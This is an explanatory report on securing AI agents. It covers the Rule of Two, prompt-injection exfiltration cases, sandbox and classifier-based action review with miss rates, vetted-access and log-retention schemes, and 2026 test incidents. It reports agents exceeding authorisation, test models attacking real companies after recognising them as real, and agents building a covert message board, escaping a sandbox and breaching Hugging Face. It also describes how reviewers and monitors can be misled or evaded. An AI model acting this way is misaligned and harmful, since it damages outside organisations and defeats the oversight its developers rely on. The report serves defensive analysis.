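| Agent | Properties kept | How the developer limits the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent cannot visit web addresses that it has made up |
| Web researcher | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox with no logged-in accounts and little private information |
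| Internal programmer | B and C | Software filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it |

### Harms that need only two properties

Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things could do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only on systems that do not matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

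The reply answers much of the objection, but it makes B harder to rule out, because a developer has to identify every system the agent could damage, including those that hold no secrets. The rule also concerns the user's security, and an agent that can't damage anything of its user's could still attack a stranger's server, as models did during testing in 2026. Meta says the rule is not enough to protect against other threats, including spam and help for attackers.

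Willison also describes an injection, found by the researcher Håkon Måløy, that spreads between Word documents. Hidden instructions in a source document can make Microsoft's Copilot assistant alter the draft it is writing and copy the instructions into that draft, which can then affect the next document. The attack requires untrusted input and the ability to edit a document, but not stealing anything.

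An agent with A and B but not C can still mislead the person who reads its answer. Meta treats misinformation in a response as one of the less serious results of prompt injection. That seems too optimistic for uses like the insurance firm's summariser, where a false summary could lead the firm to pay a fraudulent claim.

An agent with B and C can do harm by mistake, without any attacker, and the Rule of Two does not address such mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's agents have deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction and have tried to change a production database, the live one that a business depends on. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, because the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

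Property A is also harder to rule out than it looks, because a trusted user can pass on hostile text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a defence based on the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have prevented the leak.

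When an agent has all three properties, the usual way to satisfy Meta's rule is human approval, but approval fatigue weakens this safeguard. Meta mentions the risk that a user will confirm a warning without reading it. The rule therefore works best when the operator has already removed most of the reasons to ask for approval.

### Replacing prompts with a boundary

Programming agents can avoid many permission prompts by working in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. The operating system restricts which folders the agent can change, and all network traffic passes through a proxy, a separate program that allows connections only to approved destinations. The agent can run commands within these limits without asking, and the user gets a prompt when the agent tries to go outside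 them.

Both restrictions are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any secret file it could read. If only its network access were limited, it could change system files, escape the sandbox and regain access to the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex also has network access turned off by default. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, it can connect to expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

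An agent restricted to approved destinations can still leak data. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, needed access to the company's own servers, which also accepted file uploads to any customer's account. Outside researchers showed that instructions hidden in a document could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic changed the proxy to pass only requests carrying the session's own credentials, and now treats approval of a destination as approval of everything the agent can do there.

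Isolation can also make the remaining monitoring harder. Cowork's sandbox shut out the security software that companies use to watch their employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Much programming work requires actions outside a sandbox, such as downloading a package or running a test on another machine. Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier approve or block these actions in place of the user. Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and for most of its other Claude apps in late October. In auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

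In auto mode, some actions skip the classifier. Tools that only read or search files skip it because they cannot change anything. Edits inside the project folder skip it because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Actions allowed by the user's own narrow permissions also skip it, but auto mode suspends broad permissions that would allow almost any command. Other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere, go to the classifier.

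File reads are exempt because reading a file cannot delete it, and edits are exempt because a bad edit can be undone. That stops being true if somebody runs the altered program before noticing the edit. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test on 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because file edits bypassed the classifier. The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so this is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work, but it shows that exempting edits lets through some actions that should be stopped.

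The classifier has two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags. Both read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action and keeps hostile web pages out of the classifier's input. A separate probe checks incoming material and warns the agent if any of it looks like a prompt injection.

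On 10,000 real actions at Anthropic, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more harmful actions through. The share missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real overeager actions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft. With only 52 cases, the two stages' true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

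The newer results are better. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised that to only 89.6%. A tired reviewer adds almost nothing to the classifier, though a careful one might add more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In a separate pilot with Apollo Research, which attacked auto mode with artificial examples, improvements cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

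The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves had resisted nearly all the attacks and auto mode had few left to block. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than fixed tests suggest. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude then tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

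### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026. Codex runs in its sandbox without review, and when it asks to act outside it, a second agent decides whether to allow it in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven, and Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so only three reached the user. OpenAI reports that interruptions fell roughly 200-fold overall. Most actions needed no review because they stayed in the sandbox,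 and OpenAI advises users who get too many requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary before making the reviewer less strict.

In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. The catch rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the tests included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers considered many of the additional misses not serious enough to block. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the companies used different test cases.

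The two systems also give their reviewers different evidence. OpenAI's reviewer reads tool results as well as the agent's visible messages, so it can check, for instance, whether a job the agent wants to cancel belongs to the user. But hostile text in those results can also reach the reviewer. Anthropic withholds some of this context from its classifier to protect it from such text.

In Trajectory Labs' tests, 5.83% of injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. Auto-review therefore appears to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic paid for the comparison, the tests left out safeguards built into OpenAI's own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so this is weak evidence about which company's product is safer now.

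Trębacz and colleagues say their testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look benign, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks its actions. Both companies' systems stop the agent after repeated refusals, which limits how often it can try again.

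### An email agent gains a web tool

Suppose a lawyer has an agent that reads her inbox and shows her summaries. It cannot send or delete messages, open web pages or remember anything between sessions. Anyone can email her, so the agent reads untrusted input, and her inbox contains private data. It seems unable to communicate externally or change anything, so Meta's rule would let it work without approval.

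The developer first has to check how the summaries appear on the lawyer's screen. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user without asking. When the user opened one of those emails, images in it could leak data to an outsider. The lawyer's app should therefore show plain text, without links or images from the internet. If testing confirms that nothing else can carry data out, the developer can reasonably let the agent read each message without approval. The lawyer should still check the original email before acting on a summary that mentions something like a supplier's new bank details.

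The agent reads a spam email with a hidden instruction to collect the names of the user's clients and send them to a stranger. The agent cannot send them, even if it tries to obey. The instruction and the clients' names remain in its context window, the text the model works from during the session.

At eleven she asks for a court's opening hours, and the app gives the agent a tool for fetching web pages. The tool can also send private text out, because every request sends an address to the server that hosts the page, and that address can contain private text. The agent now has all three properties, and the instruction from ten o'clock may still influence what it does. Under Meta's rule, it needs supervision from this point on.

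Disconnecting the inbox at eleven would not help, because the agent has already read the emails. Meta allows an agent to change its properties within a session, but its example uses the opposite order. The agent first uses the internet without access to private data, and the developer then permanently disables communication before giving it access to internal systems.

The lawyer's safest choice is a new session that has the web tool but none of her email. She can type in the name of the court herself. If a task needs both the web tool and her email, the app can ask her to approve each web address before the agent visits it. She is more likely to read these prompts if she gets two a day rather than two hundred, although she may not notice private information encoded in a long address.

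The developer could also restrict which addresses the tool can open. Anthropic limited the web tool in its Claude chatbot to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it also allowed links on pages the tool had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since removed it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits outgoing requests more broadly. An injection can still distort ChatGPT's answers in that mode, so the lawyer would have to keep checking the bank details.

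## Which customers may use a powerful model with less monitoring?

A provider may also relax its checks because of who the customer is. A bank that has signed a contract and passed a background check is probably a safer user than a stranger with a credit card. But the bank's staff can still type whatever they like, so vetting makes misuse less likely but doesn't remove any step from the route to harm. Whether the arrangement is sensible depends on which checks the provider switches off, what replaces them, which customers qualify and what would end the arrangement.

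Under some arrangements, the provider lets through a customer's requests that its software would normally block. Under others, it keeps the blocking in place but does not keep the conversations, which prevents most later review.

### Exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic offered exemptions from its biological-weapons classifiers when it switched them on in May 2025. It considered only organisations it already had a relationship with, and checked that each one was genuine, took basic security measures and had followed the usage policy. The exemptions covered "certain classifier actions", so other blocks could stay on. Anthropic continued to monitor exempt customers and could switch the classifiers back on if it saw signs of misuse or work outside the agreed scope.

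Anthropic's policy required the replacement controls to give "equivalent levels of assurance". In its safeguards report, Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would win approval or steal an approved customer's API key, the secret string that a customer's software sends with each request to identify its account. Anthropic had hired firms to watch for leaked keys, and they looked in particular for markets in keys from exempt organisations. If the company learned of a change that seriously weakened its case, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days.

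These are reasonable precautions, but the report has much better evidence for the classifiers than for the vetting. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, and they took about 50 hours on average. The report doesn't describe a similar test in which someone tried to get approved under a false identity.

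An exempt key would also spare an attacker most of the work of jailbreaking the model, because it would avoid the classifiers, which were the harder obstacle. The model would still refuse many dangerous requests because of its training, but Anthropic wrote that publicly known jailbreaks could get past such refusals in most models of the time. Anthropic was offering up to $26,000 for a jailbreak that beat the classifiers across the whole subject, which gives a rough idea of what a stolen exempt key might be worth.

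### Trusted access in 2026

As models became better at hacking, the exemptions grew into formal programmes. In April 2026 Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The access was part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) describes as an urgent attempt to use the model's abilities for defence. Anthropic has also released later Mythos models only to approved partners. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Mythos 5.1 has safeguards designed for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

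Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published at the start of September, announced a programme to give scientists access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and expected to open enrolment soon. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains that the company also runs a Cyber Verification Program for organisations whose security work triggers the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model.

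OpenAI let in many more people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, and in April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the company should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI prefers objective tests, such as identity verification, that it can increasingly automate. Such tests are easier to apply fairly than judgements of character, but OpenAI learns from them whom to hold responsible, not what that person intends to do.

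Since August the programme, now part of a product line called Daybreak, has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave customers GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading general models, without the software that screens cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with screening on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model available through Red, completed 95.0%.

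Removing the screening made almost no difference to the most dangerous requests, because the model still refused them. Blue is more useful for ordinary defensive work, which the model will do but the screening may block. Red deserves much stricter vetting because OpenAI has also weakened the model's refusals for Red.

OpenAI has given Blue customers less freedom with its newer models. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer who wants fewer refusals from Astra needs Red, which individuals can't apply for. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, requires another approval. OpenAI is moving in the right direction, because the same background check should justify less freedom when a mistake could do more damage.

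In place of the missing safeguards, OpenAI asks customers to prove their identity and secure their access. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an identity check for businesses. Red customers must also use single sign-on, so their users log in through their own company's system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. OpenAI required individuals to start using a physical security key by September. Daybreak also stays off until an administrator enables it, and customers cannot build it into products for other people.

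Vetting customers does not prevent a model from going beyond what an honest customer authorised. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs without its deployment safety instructions, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI added checks on whether the newer model's behaviour matches what the user authorised. It also encourages Daybreak customers to use Auto-review, which automatically reviews agents' actions.

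A customer can also lose approval through no fault of its own. After making an error, OpenAI asked some users to apply again under its current rules and did not promise to restore their access. A security team that relies on the programme needs another way to work during an emergency.

### The 30-day rule

The dispute over stored conversations began with customers who wanted privacy, most of whom had no interest in hacking tools. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that, even under zero data retention, the company may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. The arrangement also excludes some features that need storage, such as batch processing.

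On 9 June 2026 Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, which it calls Covered Models. The rule applied on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Nothing changed for users of its consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. By default, no employee could read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if, for example, automated systems had flagged it, and each access was recorded in a log they could not alter.

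Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to attacks that can be detected only across many requests, including state espionage and data extortion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a later case that supports this reasoning. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that checked only one of those tasks might have classified it as routine security work.

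This is a good argument for keeping conversations for a while, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to be the one to keep them. It also doesn't show that 30 days is the right period, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out.

Regulated firms mainly objected to Anthropic holding the data. Many accepted that someone should review suspicious activity, but wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees, already cleared to see the material. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data and allows companies to store it under certain conditions, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is too sweeping when it says that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. Even when storage is legal, a firm that has promised its clients that no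 new vendor will hold their files may have to renegotiate those contracts before it can use the model.

### Logs in the customer's own cloud

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Conversations are still kept for 30 days, but the customer can store them in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials and destructive behaviour by agents. Anthropic says none of its employees has to review the results. It does not charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

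Anthropic opened the system as a public beta on 23 November. Bloomberg reporter Metz writes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that software run by the cloud service does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If it finds something, the customer gets an alert and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the conversations behind it. Help Net Security adds that the alert files contain no prompts or responses and can go straight into the customer's existing security software.

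By late November, customers could use the system through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud. Support for Microsoft's Foundry was still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

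The new system keeps the ability to compare requests over time, which was the strongest part of Anthropic's case for the 30-day rule. It may also make some alerts easier to interpret, because a bank can find out whether the employee whose key sent the requests was at work that day, and Anthropic usually can't. But the alerts only help if the bank employs somebody to read them.

The scans also have limits. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not said how long its moving window is, so outsiders cannot tell whether an attacker could escape notice by working slowly. Anthropic had argued that it needed to compare activity across accounts. If each customer's conversations stay in that customer's own storage, an attacker who divides the work among keys stolen from several companies may be harder to spot. The alerts that reach Anthropic could reveal the connection, but only if each part of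 the attack looks suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can temporarily use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for internal business applications, until they move to the new system. The usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

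This temporary arrangement is the hardest to reconcile with the argument for the 30-day rule. If some attacks are visible only across many requests, a provider that discards the requests will miss them, whoever the customer is. Anthropic seems to have accepted this gap for a few months because it thinks these customers are unlikely to cause harm. It has limited the gap by excluding the Mythos models from the offer, so requests from customers with fewer safeguards are still recorded. But some companies with products built on Claude may extend the option to their own business customers, in which case Anthropic relies partly on those companies to know who is using the model.

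### OpenAI's and Microsoft's arrangements

OpenAI kept offering zero data retention for its most capable models and tried to make it safer. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it acknowledges that checking interactions one at a time, as its existing systems did, can miss serious risks.

In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a privacy-focused system for detecting misuse. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems examine related requests together and send OpenAI a short signal naming the type of suspicious activity, without the text of the requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI can use the signal when deciding whether to act against an account. The customer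 can investigate in its own records and share details to appeal. The only content that OpenAI keeps for human review is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

The system has moved beyond the preview, at least for security customers. By late November OpenAI was telling organisations with access to GPT-6 Cyber that projects using zero data retention generally needed Private Safety Processing as well. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is reluctant to give a customer both fewer refusals and complete privacy. It had warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models where it could not see how people used them.

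The two companies' systems differ most in who acts on a warning. Anthropic's leaves the response largely to the customer, which works well against a thief but badly if the customer or the person reading the alerts is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI's signal is meant to let OpenAI act against a dishonest customer, but OpenAI has to decide without seeing the conversation. If the signal is wrong, an honest customer may have to disclose some of the material it wanted to protect in order to get its access back.

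Microsoft offers an older arrangement, called modified abuse monitoring, to businesses that use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Under its 2025 terms, Microsoft could normally store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and authorised employees could look at flagged material. It did neither for customers with modified abuse monitoring. The real-time content filter stayed on unless the customer got separate permission to change it.

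Only customers who worked with a Microsoft account team could apply for less monitoring, and they had to attest to a particular use. Microsoft's documentation said the option was intended for firms in highly regulated industries with low-risk uses that could not let Microsoft process their data to detect abuse because of their rules or legal duties. Microsoft was right to ask about the use as well as the customer. But once it stops storing a customer's conversations, it has few ways to find out whether the customer is keeping to the use it attested to.

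| Arrangement | What the provider switches off | Who qualifies | What replaces it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 exemptions | Some real-time blocks on biology | Vetted organisations with a business need | Usage monitoring and searches for leaked keys | Misuse, or work outside the agreed scope |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Some cyber screening and refusals, depending on the tier and model | Verified individuals and organisations for Blue, approved organisations for Red | Identity checks, login security and monitoring | Loss of approval |
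| Anthropic's temporary zero data retention | Storage and later review | Eligible organisations, for internal applications | Nothing new, but real-time classifiers stay on | Misuse, or the move to the new system |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Storage and human review by Anthropic | Eligible organisations | Scans of logs that the customer keeps | Failure to keep the logs |
| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI staff's access to content | Eligible API customers | Scans that send OpenAI a limited signal | Enforcement after a signal, with a right of appeal |
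| Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring | Storage and human review by Microsoft | Managed customers with a low-risk use | Nothing new, but the content filter stays on | Use beyond what the customer attested to |

### What the eligibility rules leave open

A firm in a regulated industry has a good reason to want privacy, but that reason is weak evidence that its use of the model is safe. A bank's duty to protect its clients' data does not stop one of its programmers from asking the model for an exploit. Regulation may help indirectly, because many such firms already watch for misconduct by their own staff. A provider that relies on this should ask to see how the firm monitors its own use of AI, instead of assuming that every bank does.

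Security researchers need dangerous abilities for their work, which makes them harder to monitor because their ordinary requests look like attacks. Whether such a request is legitimate depends on whether the researcher has permission to test the target. OpenAI's rules require this permission, but a monitor can enforce the rule only if it has been given a list of the systems the researcher may test.

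Limiting a model to internal use is more informative. If only employees can reach the model, the provider no longer has to worry about anonymous members of the public, who make up most of the people who might misuse a chatbot. But an employee can still misuse the model, hostile documents can mislead it, and someone who steals an employee's credentials can use it anonymously through the company's account.

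In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used API keys stolen from paying customers, including American companies, to reach its Azure OpenAI service. It said they had written software that let other people create images with the stolen access and helped them get round the content filters. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said that the network, which it calls Storm-2139, had resold access and that users had made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

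Knowing who its customers were did not tell Microsoft who was sending the requests. The case shows that criminals steal customers' keys and can build a business on them. A key that also came with fewer safeguards or no stored records would be more valuable to them. The case doesn't show that modified abuse monitoring caused any harm, because it was not specifically about customers with that exemption. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had also seen misuse involving stolen or misappropriated enterprise credentials, which it said was difficult to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

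Suppose a thief gets a key from a bank's internal programming assistant and spends a week preparing to attack another company. Under Anthropic's temporary zero data retention, real-time classifiers check each request and may block obviously harmful ones. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results, so it could notice a series of blocked requests. But if the thief divides the work into harmless-looking requests, no one can piece them together later. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scan of the bank's stored logs might find the pattern, and the bank could cancel the key.

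The bank can also make the key harder to use. OpenAI requires requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from registered network addresses, which would stop a thief who had the key but could not send traffic through the bank's network. This protects against misuse much better than a promise to keep the key secret, and it reduces the customer's privacy only slightly because nobody has to read the conversations. It would not stop an employee who uses the model from the bank's own network, so the bank still needs to record what its staff ask for and have someone other than those staff check the records.

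## What happened when models were tested without the usual monitoring?

Some of the least monitored AI models of 2026 were those being tested. Before releasing a model, developers want to measure how well it can break into computers. A filter that blocks hacking would spoil the measurement, so testers turn it off. Many testers also did not monitor the model closely, because they believed it was in a sealed environment and could attack only simulated targets. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that models under test had acted against real people or organisations.

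The models reached the outside world in different ways. No one noticed that Anthropic's test environment was open to the internet. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier the company had built. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access because it judged the risk acceptable.

### Why testers turn safeguards off

The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's models took these tests without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany the public versions, though they kept their safety training. OpenAI also ran its tests without Auto-review or the standing instructions it gives its public models. AISI is a trusted testing partner, so it can switch off the developers' cybersecurity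 classifiers.

Testers have a good reason to turn off a classifier that blocks attacks, since it would block what they want to measure. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches the model and alerts somebody when it strays outside the test, because such a monitor doesn't affect the score of a model that stays inside. Omitting the monitor makes sense only if the model can't get outside the test, and Anthropic accepts that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic adds that a simulation with fictional targets can look low-risk because nothing in it is real.

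Depending on containment alone is a poor choice for cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that these tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Even if a model misbehaves in only one run out of 20,000, a large testing programme will probably include such a run.

### An open connection at Irregular

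Anthropic wrongly trusted an outside firm, Irregular, to have sealed its test environments. Irregular builds and helps to run cybersecurity tests for AI developers, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic went through the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500, across three incidents.

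Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the runs. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real website, and when the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real site. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

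Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It later dismissed this concern, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

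The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it determined that the target was real.

Anthropic says the models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Such attacks don't require an exceptional model, so nobody could have relied on the argument that the model lacked the ability. The case for safety depended entirely on a network setting that nobody had checked, which is the weakest kind of evidence that a model has no route to harm. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine might have exposed the mistake.

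Anthropic also repeated the mistake in its prompt, which told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access. They therefore had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed the permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That is plausible, but the prompt can't be the full explanation, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real.

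The evidence had been in Anthropic's records since April. The company began its review on 23 July and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found all three incidents. Anthropic had reviewed some high-risk tests while they were running, but for most it only did automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and a sample can easily miss events this rare.

OpenAI (2026) reports a nearly identical incident in a statement on third-party tests. Irregular contacted OpenAI on 29 July about a test in which an OpenAI model had attacked a real website. The model was again told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model exploited what seemed to be a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for the site. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular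 had found no effect beyond the site's own data. It paused the tests, added safeguards and began a white paper on containment.

A developer that uses an outside testing firm depends on that firm's network settings, as do the firm's other clients. Neither developer could have found this error by inspecting its own systems.

### A broken barrier at OpenAI

OpenAI had better reason to believe that its own test environment was sealed. It had tested and validated the sandboxes, and the models inside them had no direct connection to the internet. But the models could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. A route out therefore existed, although it was blocked, and the models found flaws in the service that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer had known about.

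An internal research prototype did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

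OpenAI already had a monitor that might have caught this. Chain-of-thought monitoring uses software to check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran it on many of its most advanced training runs and on a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had considered the monitored uses the riskiest because they could combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The cybersecurity tests also had a capable model, tools and a link to a shared internal service. The main difference was that OpenAI believed it had contained the tests.

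### The signs OpenAI missed

People and ordinary security software at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem well before the break-in. The company's own reconstruction gives this sequence:

- **12 May:** during training, an agent left a note for other agents in the package service. Others found it and replied, and the service became an improvised message board.
- **26 May:** agents used the service to reach the internet. At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
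- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** after the agents' heavy use had knocked out the service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
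- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted the tests.
- **8 July:** agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.
- **11 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** another security alert, about activity in OpenAI's own systems, led to the investigation that uncovered the rest.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how important the message board was, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July.

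Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. The failure to act seems more serious. On 27 June the responders knew that agents in a supposedly isolated test were communicating and moving through the network, which showed that the isolation was not working. Any basis OpenAI had for testing without the monitor was gone by then, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

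### What the usual safeguards would have done

OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards it had left out would have helped. It found that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

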